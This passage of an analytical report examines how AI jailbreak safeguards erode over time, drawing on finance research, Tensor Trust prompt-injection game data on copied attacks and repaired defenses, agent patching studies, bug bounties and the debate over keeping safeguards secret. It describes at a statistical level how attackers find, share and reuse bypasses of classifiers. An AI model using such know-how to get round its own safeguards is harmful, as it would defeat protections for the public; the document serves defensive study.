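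Access resumed on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Since Anthropic trained it to stop that technique, the figure is close to an in-sample result and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new variations. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

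The government learned of this bypass within three days of release, but it was narrow. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and as of June 30 it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The first bypass can therefore come very soon after release, long before a dangerous one.

Anthropic builds what it calls a safety margin into its classifiers, which deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers' boundary then reaches mostly harmless material. A larger margin also interferes with legitimate work more often.

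Anthropic also invites researchers to report cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and said it was forming a team to monitor reports around the clock. In a draft severity scale, it rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

A bypass can lose its value without being patched. The draft gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, this jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak would still work, but it would no longer give an attacker an advantage, much like a trading signal that everyone uses.

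A safeguard may also do much good for only a limited time. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer," the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it in practice. Strong safeguards on the leading models lengthen this period, which gives defenders more time to prepare. But if downloadable models reach the same cyber capability after 4 to 7 months, a safeguard adds less protection after that point, because attackers can use those models instead. The lag may be different for biological misuse, where a longer-lasting safeguard could still be valuable.

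Developers can also detect and ban malicious users, which AISI lists among the available safeguards. Anthropic limits access to some capabilities and analyzes past use for signs of misuse. AISI's timings don't measure how many accounts an ordinary attacker would lose during seven hours of failed attempts, so they may understate how hard it is to attack a closely monitored product. These measures don't work for a model that people have downloaded, because its developer can't monitor their use or patch their copies.

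Developers can also slow the development of new models. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a training delay at the company (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether an AI system can be misused depends on which safeguards its developers use and how they test them. A delay can give a company more time for that work before its next model. However, it does nothing to protect models that are already public, and attackers' own models can keep improving during the delay.

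## Copied attacks and repaired defenses in the Tensor Trust game

When a developer patches a jailbreak, outsiders rarely learn how many people had already copied it or how well the patch held up. Players of the online game Tensor Trust left a record of both. The game fits the bypass mapping, in which a working attack corresponds to a trading strategy that loses its edge.

### A bank guarded by instructions

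Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2024) built the game *Tensor Trust* to study prompt injections written by people. Each player protects a bank account of play money by writing instructions for a language model. The instructions tell the model to reply "access granted" to anyone who enters a secret code and to refuse everyone else. The game accepts a defense only if the model grants access to someone who enters the correct code, so a player can't tell the model to refuse everyone.

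To attack, a player picks another account and submits text, which the game passes to the model along with the owner's instructions. The attacker sees the model's reply but not the instructions. If the reply is exactly "access granted," the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the owner's balance. Otherwise the owner earns a small reward.

Players can also see the full text of every attack on their own account, the model's reply and whether the attack worked. Toyer and colleagues expected players to use this history both to repair their defenses and to copy successful attacks. They report that strategies spread in "waves" until most active accounts could resist them. Over the first nine weeks, players moved from simple requests to a role-play script, and later to a trick that relied on a rare word. The chart of these waves shows how common each strategy was, not how often it worked, so players may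 have dropped a strategy because defenses had improved or because they had seen a better one.

### Attacks that players received and attacks they didn't

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) analyzes all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. About 416,000 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest were tests, mostly by players trying to break their own defenses.

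The researchers compared each attack a player received with similar attacks that the same player didn't receive. Simply counting copied attacks would be misleading, because active players both receive and send more attacks, and players might also learn of a popular text elsewhere, such as in a chat group.

For each attack a player received, the researchers picked up to five comparison texts that people had used in the previous 24 hours against accounts with the same model and a similar balance. They left out any text that the player had already used or would receive in the next two weeks. The player could still have invented a comparison text or heard about it elsewhere, but could not have read it in the account's history. The table shows how often players used the received attacks and the comparison texts against someone else within a week.

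| Attack text | Reused within a week |
|---|---|
| Received, and it beat the player's defense | 10.0% |
| Received, and it made the model reveal the access code | 7.4% |
| Received, and the reply only looked like a success | 1.0% |
| Received, and it failed | 0.7% |
| Matched text that the player didn't receive | 0.03% |

The gap between the first and last rows was still 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points after adjusting for each text's popularity and for differences between texts.

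The middle row covers attacks whose replies began with "access granted" but went on to say something else. The game counts these attacks as failures. A research assistant who didn't know the study's questions judged that 98% of a sample of the replies seemed to grant access at least partly. Players still copied these attacks about as rarely as ordinary failures. They did copy many attacks that revealed the code, but in most cases the attacker entered the code soon afterward and took the money. Players therefore seem to have copied attacks that paid off, much as investors copy strategies with published returns.

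The attacks were not randomly assigned, so something other than the history could explain part of the gap. For instance, attackers and their targets might have been friends who shared tricks. If so, the targets should also have picked up the attacker's other texts, but they used those no more often than the matched texts. General sharing between friends is therefore unlikely, though a friend could still have passed on only the one attack that worked.

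### Most copying came within a day

In the two weeks after players received successful attacks, 81% of the copying happened on the first day. If copying slowed exponentially, half of it happened within about 10 hours. Published stock predictors took years to reach their largest losses, but a player can copy an attack just by pasting text.

The game was close to ideal for copying because the history showed players a complete attack, proof that it worked, and a rough idea of what it was worth. A jailbreak should spread more slowly if its finder keeps it private or describes it only in general terms, but an AI agent that reads attack reports automatically could copy an attack in seconds.

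Even so, players copied only 10% of the attacks that had beaten them. Many players probably never saw the attacks. Players who had been active in the hour before an attack arrived were about 37 percentage points more likely to copy it if it succeeded than if it failed. For everyone else, the difference was less than 5 percentage points.

Copying was also concentrated among players who were already attacking others. Success raised the chance of copying by 17.4 points for players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, but by only 0.4 points for those who had made none. Losing money to an attack didn't make players more likely to attack someone in the following week, but it affected which texts they used if they attacked.

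The study gives weaker evidence about whether reading attacks turns newcomers into attackers. Only six of the 3,244 attackers began with a text they had received, but only 77 had received any attack before making their first, so few could have begun that way. Everyone in the sample had also chosen to play a game about attacking. If the pattern does hold for jailbreaks, publishing one would mainly help people who are already trying to misuse a model.

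Copied attacks were disproportionately successful. Excluding short texts and attacks that only entered a stolen code, texts that attackers had received before first using them made up 8.9% of attacks but 23.2% of successes. They worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. Close variants of received texts accounted for another 14.8% of successes.

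Hiding the history might therefore have prevented up to about 38% of successes. The true figure is probably lower, since some attackers would have invented or heard of another attack that worked. Nearly half of all successes came from texts that the attacker was the first to use, and secrecy would have done little to stop those.

### What happened after a repair

Among breached owners who returned to the game within a week, 32% had changed their defense within an hour of the breach, 62% within a day and 78% within a week. Many also used the same attack, or a close variant, against someone else (15% within an hour and 45% within a week), though some of them may have known the attack already.

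Owners returned within a week in only 27% of breaches, and they changed their defense within a week in only 21% of all breaches.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether the changes helped by grouping near-identical attack texts into families and tracking the family that had caused each breach. The table shows how often later attacks from that family succeeded.

| Target of the attack | Before the change | After the change |
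|---|---|---|
| The player who changed the defense | 52% | 22% |
| Other players in the same periods | 25% | 26% |

The second row is needed because an attack can become less successful for reasons unrelated to the repair. For example, attackers might start using it carelessly, which would make it fail more often against everyone. A difference-in-differences estimate removes such general changes by subtracting the change for other players from the change for the player who made the repair. In the table, the attack's success fell 30 points against the player who made the repair and rose 1 point against other players, a relative fall of 31 points.

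That figure isn't quite a fair comparison, because attackers returned to some accounts only before the change and to many others only after it. The main estimate uses the 203 breaches in which the same family attacked both the breached player and other players, both before and after the change. In these, attack success fell 24.5 points more against the player who made the repair than against the others. The 95% interval runs from 13.3 to 36.2 points, so the repairs very likely helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

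When nobody changed the defense, later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time, so the weakness evidently didn't go away by itself. This rate helps in judging whether the fall was partly luck, because players entered the comparison when an attack had just beaten them, and their defenses might have looked weaker than they were.

The 22% success rate is close to the 26% for other players, so the typical repair seems to have turned an unusually weak defense into an ordinary one. But the exact text that had caused the breach still worked 36% of the time after the change, even though the owner could read and test it.

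Repairs also seem to have worked best against the exact attack the owner had seen. The estimated benefit was 47.4 points against that text, 24.5 points against its family, and 16.5 points when the family was defined more loosely to include less similar texts. Each estimate uses a somewhat different set of breaches, so the comparison is rough.

The 203 breaches are not typical either. They involve popular attacks and experienced players, and the median repair came about 17 hours after the breach, compared with 3 hours for all breaches that led to a repair. Players also chose when to repair their defenses, and attackers chose whether to come back. An experiment that ran the same attacks against every old and new defense would avoid these problems.

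The success rate against other players barely changed during these periods, which lasted a week at most. Each repair protected one account, and an attacker could use the same text against the next one. A bypass's success rate should fall much more suddenly when a company can patch one model for all its users, but not when people run their own downloaded copies.

### Old models and play money

The game used language models from 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo defended against 78% of the attacks on other players. Newer models resist the same attacks better. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini on attacks from the game. The model resisted 86% or 76% of them, depending on how the researchers delivered the defender's instructions, and 94% or 91% after additional training.

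In the original tests by Toyer and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted only 18% of attacks that tried to gain access without the code. That score was bound to be low, because they had selected attacks that beat at least two of three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scores for GPT-5 Mini may be too high, because the game's players never had a chance to adapt to it. The game therefore provides evidence about how people copy attacks and repair defenses, but not about how robust today's models are.

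Play money affects both how players copy attacks and how they repair defenses. Players are allowed to attack each other and risk almost nothing by doing so, whereas a criminal who copies a fraud technique risks prison but might earn much more. Real attackers could therefore copy more slowly or more quickly than players did. The effect on repairs is clearer, because a bank losing real money would surely fix its defenses more than 27% of the time.

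### AI agents that repair software

The players wrote their attacks and repairs mostly by hand, but AI agents can now do both. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had agents attack and repair software in five test environments. Most of the flaws were real, and some were still unknown to the public. In 117 rounds, a defending agent changed the program's code and an attacking agent then responded, and the attacker won 115 of them.

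This looks far worse than the results from the game, but the attacker also won if the repaired program failed to build or no longer did its job. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the attacker's 115 wins bypassed a working repair. The rounds were also parts of longer sessions, so repeated failures on one difficult flaw count several times. One environment supplied 49 of the rounds and both of the defender's wins.

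Agents often produce faulty repairs even when nobody adapts to them. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on flaws in real programs. The best three stopped the original exploit in more than 97% of tasks. Their success rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried several exploits for each flaw, and to about half when the repaired program also had to keep working normally. The tasks were harder than average because the researchers chose flaws whose cause lay outside the code where the program crashed.

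Other tests come closer to measuring how often an attacker can get around a repair that worked at first. Heldt and colleagues also tested other exploits on programs where the original one had stopped working. At least one succeeded in 92 of 524 checks (18%), though some of those repairs were unfinished. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for new ways to exploit a flaw after a repair had blocked the first one. The agent succeeded in 41 of 101 runs. Some of its exploits may have been minor variations on the original, but a stronger model than the small one they used might have found more. These results suggest that a repair that passes its first test later fails perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of the time, which is bad but much better than 115 out of 117.

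Part of the remaining contrast with the game comes from how the experiments count success. After a typical repair in Tensor Trust, an attack from the same family had a 22% chance of success. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at those odds, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time. A repair can therefore more than halve the success rate of each attempt, and a persistent attacker can still get through nearly every time.

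The attackers' options were different too. Players in the game couldn't read a defender's instructions, but if they failed against one account, they could move on to an easier one. The software agents had a single target and could read each repair. The game is probably the better guide to spam and ordinary fraud, where attackers have many possible targets. The software experiment is closer to an expert's determined attempt to break one safeguard, especially if its design is public.

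Defenders can also learn from repeated attacks. *CoDeL* (2026) reports a test of automated defense updates against an evolving prompt-injection attacker. The attacker's success rate rose from 27% to 66% against a fixed defense, but fell from 29% to 3% over ten rounds when the defense also evolved. Iranmanesh and colleagues gave each new exploit back to the repairing agent, which had to block it along with the earlier ones. They then tested the repairs on exploits the agents had never seen. The repairs blocked an average of 85% of these exploits, compared with 78% for repairs made in a single pass, and the average cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09.

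## Which findings from finance carry over

Finance research suggests six predictions about a fixed safeguard. Evidence from spam filters, malware classifiers, card fraud, jailbreak defenses and Tensor Trust supports some of them well. Others hold only for certain kinds of attacker.

| Prediction | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reported performance is inflated before anyone adapts | Yes, but the size of the loss doesn't | Many safeguards have never faced a serious opponent in testing |
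| Disclosure speeds decline | Yes for a working bypass, less clearly for a design | People copy attacks that they have seen succeed |
| Cheap exploitation brings faster decline | Partly | Cost explains how strong a safeguard is better than how fast it weakens |
| Decline stops at a floor | Only on average, and against attackers who want a profit | Better tools lower the floor, and some attackers ignore costs |
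| Shared strategies fail together | Probably | Different companies' models share weaknesses, but nobody has measured the timing |
| Automation shortens the time available | Probably | It speeds up attacks on a fixed safeguard, and nobody is repairing it |

### The evidence for each prediction

The best-supported prediction is that a safeguard will perform worse in use than in its developers' tests. Android malware classifiers scored worse as soon as researchers tested them on apps newer than their training data, and one prompt-injection detector with a perfect benchmark score caught nothing in a new set of documents. Some trading strategies also perform worse than reported from the start. Swedroe writes in *Published Results Impact Future Results* that McLean and Pontiff could replicate the reported results for only 85 of their 97 predictors, though incomplete descriptions and revised databases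 may explain some of the failures.

The size of the loss doesn't carry over. Overfitting reduced the average predictor's return by at most 26%, whereas some jailbreak defenses lost nearly all their effectiveness when researchers retested them. One likely reason is that the historical prices in a trading test already reflect what rival traders did, while many jailbreak defenses had previously been tested only against old attacks designed for other targets.

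Developers may also test a different system from the one they release. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers protections for models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Much of its evidence comes from people attacking earlier versions of the classifiers. The released classifiers are smaller and are designed to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic warns that they may therefore be less robust.

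The evidence on disclosure is stronger for bypasses than for trading strategies. Publication reduced a predictor's return by at most a third, and possibly not at all. Tensor Trust players were hundreds of times more likely to use an attack that had just beaten them than a similar one they hadn't received. They also passed attacks on. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found 3,896 cases in which a player received a text before first using it. In 18% of these cases, the sender had received it from someone else, and the longest chain included seven players.

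Disclosure also helped the players repair their defenses, so on balance it could either strengthen or weaken a safeguard that is maintained. A fixed safeguard doesn't get this benefit. Publishing a safeguard's design seems to do less damage than publishing a bypass. One SpamAssassin rule kept working for four months while anyone could read it, but this is a single example, chosen because it lasted, so it isn't enough to establish the difference.

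Cost predicts how fast a defense erodes less reliably than one might expect. In finance, trading costs explained the size of a predictor's returns better than they explained how much those returns fell after publication. FAR.AI's cost estimates for universal jailbreaks compare the strength of frontier models' defenses at one time, so they don't show how fast those defenses erode. The best evidence on speed comes from a few spam-filter rules. Rules that spammers could evade with a trivial correction almost stopped matching spam, while one that depended on the spammers' hijacked computers matched more spam than before.

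Attacks that take less work to find should still be found sooner, because more people will think them worth looking for. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons classifiers. If a skilled tester needs 50 hours to find one, the maximum payment works out to $520 an hour. If better software cut the search to five hours, the same payment would work out to $5,200 an hour and presumably attract many more people. This is a reasonable inference, but no study has tracked a safeguard while the work needed to attack it changed.

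A defense's effectiveness stops falling at some floor when attackers want money and have easier ways to get it. Old spam filters kept catching careless senders, and losses from counterfeit British cards leveled off. The malware record is less reassuring, because a floor that seemed clear in yearly scores disappeared in quarterly ones. A floor can also drop later. Mined trading strategies kept most of their return for decades and then lost much of it after 2004, and a safeguard that works against today's attacking models may likewise fail against next year's.

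McLean and Pontiff found that published predictors began to move together once investors knew about them. There is some evidence that AI safeguards likewise share weaknesses. Anthropic says that many widely known universal jailbreaks get around the refusals of most models that have no separate classifiers. A business that uses a second company's model as a backup may therefore get little extra protection. Nobody has tested whether shared weaknesses make safeguards fail in the same week, which is the closer equivalent of August 2007.

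Automation has made some attacks faster, and AISI now has software that generates universal jailbreaks. Automation also speeds up repairs. Anthropic uses language models to write variations on a reported jailbreak, then trains a new classifier on them. This takes 30 to 40 minutes, plus an hour or two for evaluation. In a test on about 16,000 old attack prompts, training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. However, the people who wrote the later prompts had no chance to adapt to the new classifier. False alarms on one set of biology questions also rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

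Releasing the new classifier can take days. If it takes three, instant training and evaluation would shorten the whole repair by less than 4%. Companies therefore need faster releases as well as faster training to keep up with automated attackers, and a safeguard that is never updated gets no benefit from either while attacks on it speed up.

### A bypass stays open until someone closes it

Traders who profit from a pricing error also correct it, whether or not they mean to. Spammers who exploit a gap in a filter don't narrow it, so others can use it just as easily until a defender notices and closes it.

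Heavy use makes a bypass easier to notice. Suppose each use has a 0.1% chance of alerting the developer, who then needs five days to fix the defense.

| Uses a day | Average time until repair | Average total uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 days | 1,050 |
| 1,000 | 6 days | 6,000 |

The popular bypass disappears much sooner but does almost six times as much harm. A short life for a trading strategy usually means that later users earned little, but for a bypass it may mean that a great many people used it at once. Half-life in days is therefore a poor measure of the damage a bypass does.

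Anthropic finds bypasses of its weapons classifiers by paying for private reports, running slower and more powerful classifiers over past conversations, and hiring companies to watch public forums and black markets. It can often fix a weakness in 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers, but fixing a fundamental one could take weeks or months. In 2025, it expected highly effective public universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

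That forecast depends as much on how quickly the classifiers are repaired as on how hard they are to break. If repairs take five days, a new public jailbreak could appear every 25 to 50 days and the forecast would still come true. If nobody repaired the classifiers, the first jailbreak would leave them open permanently. The forecast is also a company's judgment about its own product, not a measured rate.

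Anthropic learned about the Fable 5 bypass from a report by researchers at another company, and most Tensor Trust players whose defenses were breached didn't return within a week. A long period without reports can therefore mean either that nobody has found a bypass or that nobody has told the developer. Investors also struggle to see who else is in a trade, but they can watch their returns shrink.

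### Averages and single successes

Finance research measures average returns, but where a single successful attack does serious harm, even a tiny drop in a safeguard's average success rate can matter a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people try to get help with a weapon and a safeguard stops 99.9% of them, so one succeeds. If it later stops 99.8%, that drop of a tenth of a percentage point doubles the number who succeed. No finance study could detect such a small change. The standard error on McLean and Pontiff's estimate of the average decline in returns was about 15% of the original return.

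The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. Anthropic's main concern is someone with a basic scientific education, who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months and so would need a universal jailbreak.

In a public challenge, 339 people got past earlier versions of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past them on all eight, and Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. The number of failures therefore depends on whether getting past one question counts or all eight are required. The answers usually had less detail than an unguarded model would have given, though partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

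Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance would be enough. In those cases the time to the first bypass matters most.

### Secret strategies and published jailbreaks

Traders who find a profitable pattern usually keep it secret, because they earn less from it as others start using it. Someone who finds a jailbreak may gain more by publishing it if they want attention. SecurityWeek covered an AI researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the researcher had bypassed the model's own refusals but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. The number of public claims is therefore an unreliable measure of serious bypasses, though developers can investigate each claim.

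A private bypass could last much longer than a secret trading strategy. Rivals who independently find the strategy wear it down just by trading on it, but other people who find the bypass don't weaken it unless one of them reports it or uses it carelessly. The bypasses with known repair dates are the ones that developers found out about, so an average lifespan based on those dates will make bypasses look shorter-lived than they are.

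Selling a bypass is riskier than using it quietly, because any buyer could report it for the bounty. If ten people buy one and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. Anthropic uses a version of this argument to suggest that a black-market jailbreak is an unlikely route to a weapon. The argument is weaker if the seller can find one trustworthy buyer, or if the jailbreak is worth much more than $26,000 to buyers. Anthropic treats a black-market price above its bounty as a reason to raise the bounty.

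### Money, status and harm

The finance findings about costs, floors and displacement apply best to attackers who want money, because a developer can deter them by making an attack somewhat less profitable than their other options.

Stronger safeguards may instead attract more attackers who want status, because breaking the strongest safeguard on the best-known model brings more attention than breaking one that everyone has already broken. These attackers may also stop after one public demonstration, in which case the first bypass would come very early but the average would hardly change.

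Someone who wants to cause a single disaster doesn't need to make a profit or repeat the attack. Raising the cost of an attack from $50 to $80 might stop a spammer but would hardly matter to this person. Lack of skill is probably a bigger obstacle. Anthropic thinks the most likely danger is an attacker who finds a working universal jailbreak through an ordinary internet search, so people who publish jailbreaks for attention could supply one to a more dangerous person who couldn't have discovered it alone.

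Anthropic also expects fairly few people to look for jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers, because the classifiers block a narrow range of uses and legitimate researchers can apply for an exemption. That should reduce the number of people who attack them for convenience or profit, but it does much less to deter people who enjoy the challenge.

### Should developers keep their safeguards secret?

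If disclosure helps attackers, publishing as little as possible still may not be a good remedy. Security researchers have argued against relying on secrecy since long before AI. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should cause no trouble if the enemy stole the system. Shannon, the founder of information theory, later turned this into a working assumption that the enemy knows the system.

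Kerckhoffs's principle allows some secrecy. A good code has a public design and a secret key, which its owner can replace in moments if it is stolen. The closest thing a classifier has to a key is its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine what it blocks. If they leak, the developer has to train another classifier, and one trained on similar data may have many of the same weaknesses.

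Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply the principle to AI. They concede that hiding a design can help, since attackers have more work to do if a developer builds the best protection it can and then keeps it secret. They object to secrecy as the main protection. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a company that expects nobody to look may not build carefully. Publishing a flaw also teaches other developers what to avoid.

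Coordinated disclosure is a common compromise. Someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the finding. The security expert Bruce Schneier has warned that open code is safer only if people really study it and developers fix the problems promptly.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, offer a mathematical argument for openness. In their model, honest researchers and criminals choose which system to search for flaws. Honest researchers report what they find, and criminals exploit it or sell it. Among those who search a given system, a person's chance of being first is their skill weight divided by everyone's total, so three equally skilled people have a one-third chance each. Studying an open system is free, while studying a closed one costs k. With one system of each kind, a person prefers the closed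 system if

z(V_C P_C − V_O P_O) > k

V is a system's value as a target, P is the person's chance of finding a flaw first, and z is their gain from success. The subscripts C and O stand for closed and open.

Suppose a flaw in either the open or the closed system is worth $100,000 to a criminal and $10,000 to an honest researcher. Fewer people search the closed system, so each has a 30% chance of finding a flaw first there, compared with 10% in the open one. Choosing the closed system therefore raises the criminal's expected gain by $20,000 and the researcher's by $2,000. If the closed system costs $5,000 more to study, the criminal will choose it and the researcher will choose the open one.

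Park and Park prove that when enough people are searching, criminals are more likely to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one. The proof assumes that criminals tend to gain more from a flaw than honest researchers do, that the two groups are equally skilled, and that at least some honest researchers can study the open system for free. If studying it has a small cost for everyone, the proof no longer guarantees the result, though Park and Park think it would usually hold in practice. They know of no earlier rigorous study, theoretical or empirical, that tests the case against secrecy.

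The paper's model stops when somebody finds a flaw, which seriously limits how well it applies here. The paper notes that AI tools already find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and suggests that this could strengthen its result by discouraging honest researchers. But if a reported flaw goes unfixed for months, it matters much less that an honest person found it first. A safeguard that never changes is the extreme case, because nobody acts on the reports at all. Openness could still help users learn to stop relying on the safeguard, but it wouldn't make the safeguard stronger.

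In the model, "open" includes promising not to sue researchers and paying them for reports, as well as publication. A company can do the first two while keeping its classifiers secret. In the example above, a $26,000 bounty on the closed system would raise the researcher's reward to $36,000. The expected gain from choosing that system would rise from $2,000 to $9,800, well above the $5,000 cost. The model therefore supports inviting scrutiny more strongly than it supports publishing every detail.

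Anthropic uses a mixture of this kind. Its 2025 safeguards report omits information that might help attackers, but for Fable 5 the company published a detailed list of the cyber uses its classifiers should block. Before launch, government bodies and private organizations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5, and Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak. This testing lets outsiders examine a closed system to some extent, although Anthropic chose many of them and the public can't check their work.

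There is direct evidence that hiding a defense's details can help. The automated attack on the agent defense MELON succeeded less often without information about the defense, but still on about three-quarters of tasks. The contest participants in the same study beat every challenge without such information.

Attackers can also learn a lot about a product by using it. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to another model. Honest users need that information, but attackers can use it to learn which attempts failed. Lowd and Meek used this kind of feedback against simple filters. Keeping the design secret therefore delays attackers, but probably for less time as they automate their attempts.

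The case for secrecy is stronger for working bypasses. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a public jailbreak gets the highest score for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Anthropic also endorses the usual view that responsible publication of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. These positions are compatible because thousands of organizations may have to update a flawed program, so they all need to know about the flaw, while only the developer can repair a model that it runs on its own computers. Telling everyone else about a jailbreak mainly helps attackers until the repair is ready.

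Other developers are an important exception, because their models may have the same weakness. A private report to one company leaves the rest exposed, and a developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Sharing reports among developers before publication would help with the first problem but not the second.

Partial disclosure might preserve some of the benefit. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that security tools could describe the technique behind an attack without showing its full text. In their data, players rarely copied attacks that only looked successful, but they used related texts about as often after these near-misses as after real successes. A description may therefore be enough for people who can work out a variation, even if it stops those who only copy and paste.

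On balance, developers should publish a safeguard's general design and test results, keep its weights and scores private, and withhold working bypasses until they have fixed them. They should also measure how much the safeguard depends on secrecy, by giving one group of testers the private details and another only the public information. If the informed group breaks the safeguard in an hour and the other needs a week, a leak would remove nearly all of its protection, and the developer should have a replacement ready.

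## Estimating how long a fixed safeguard lasts

The following estimate of how long a safeguard lasts without updates is illustrative. A few of its inputs come from published tests, and the rest are assumptions.

### Applying the finance percentage directly

The quickest method is to apply the average decline from finance to the safeguard's block rate. Published stock predictors lost 58% of their return, so a defense that blocks 95% of attacks would end up blocking about 40% (42% of 95%).

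When researchers retested published jailbreak defenses, attacks succeeded on more than 90% of tasks against most of them. The retests counted tasks and allowed many attempts at each, whereas the 60% is a share of attempts, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that safeguards decay further than trading strategies. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, an attacker has a 94% chance of succeeding within three. Even the original defense, with no decay, would let an attacker through 90% of the time within 45 attempts.

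The method also gives odd results for strong defenses. A defense that blocks 99.9% of attacks would fall to blocking 42%, almost the same level as the defense that started at 95%, even though the stronger defense originally let through only a fiftieth as many attacks.

The finance evidence also doesn't show which measure should fall by 58%. Applying that percentage to the time an expert needs to break a safeguard would cut seven hours to about three, but this estimate is no better supported than the 60%.

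### Waiting for the first bypass

A simple model of the time to the first bypass assumes that every attacker finds bypasses at the same constant rate, r per hour of work. The chance that one attacker has found nothing after t hours is exp(−rt). For N attackers who work independently, these chances multiply:

P(no bypass by time t) = exp(−Nrt)

If N attackers each succeed at an average rate r, the average wait for the first break is 1/(Nr). AISI's expert took about seven hours to break the stronger of two systems. If seven hours is the average, ten such attackers working at once would need an average of 42 minutes, and the safeguard would have a 24% chance of surviving the first hour.

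But the seven hours came from a single test, and under this model the 95% range for the true average is about 2 to 280 hours. For ten attackers, the range is 11 minutes to more than a day.

Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers suggest longer waits. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked testers to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Against an older system, testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours by their own count. Against a system that reads each reply together with the request, they found one, after 100 hours. Against the final system, they found none in more than 1,700 hours.

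The 27-hour average covers only the successful searches, so it underestimates the wait. For example, if four people succeed after an average of 27 hours and six others give up after 100 hours each, the ten spend a total of 708 hours to find four jailbreaks, or 177 hours per jailbreak.

Testers found no jailbreak of the final system in 1,700 hours of work. If the average time to find a jailbreak were below about 570 hours, they would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one. So the average is probably at least 570 hours for testers like these, about 80 times AISI's figure. It may be much shorter for the best attackers. Experts outside the bounty program used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system.

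### When ten attackers are not ten searches

Ten attackers cut the wait to a tenth only if they try different attacks. If all ten try the same attacks in the same order, they search as one, like the funds with identical models, and the wait goes back to seven hours. If they form three groups, each with its own set of attacks, the wait is about 2.3 hours.

Knowledge also carries over from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), outside testers who have worked on many launches already know the company's safeguards, so they don't start from scratch on each new model. The hours they spend on a new model therefore exclude much of the work behind a successful attack, and a newcomer would probably need longer.

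Differences in skill are easier to handle, because the sum of the attackers' individual rates can replace Nr. If one expert needs 7 hours on average and nine novices average 100 hours each, the first success takes 4.3 hours on average. The expert accounts for about three-fifths of the group's rate, so a count of attackers is of little use unless it shows how many are experts.

A minimum learning time has a larger effect. If everyone needs five hours to understand a safeguard and then two more, on average, to find a bypass, one person still needs seven hours on average. But ten people need 5 + 2/10 = 5.2 hours instead of 0.7, and a thousand need just over five.

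Experiments on ordinary computer systems give this pattern some support. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) proposes that attackers go through three phases. They rarely succeed while learning, succeed much more often in a standard phase, and then succeed rarely once they have to innovate. In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if breaches happened at a constant rate. But developers of frontier models try to block the standard attacks before release, so attackers may spend most of their time in the innovative phase, where there is less evidence for a constant rate.

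*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) replaces the single rate with three processes that depend on the attacker's skill and the known vulnerabilities. A similar model might suit AI safeguards better, but it would need even more data.

### The quiet period after a software release

A constant rate implies that attackers are as likely to find a flaw on the first day as on any later day. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, provide a good test of this for ordinary software. They collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular programs and the dates when exploitable flaws became public between 1999 and early 2008. For each version, they compared the wait from release to the first reported flaw with the wait from then to the second.

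If the rate were constant, the first wait would be longer than the second about half the time. It was longer for 431 versions, or 62%. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Most new versions therefore had a quiet period, which Clark and colleagues call a honeymoon.

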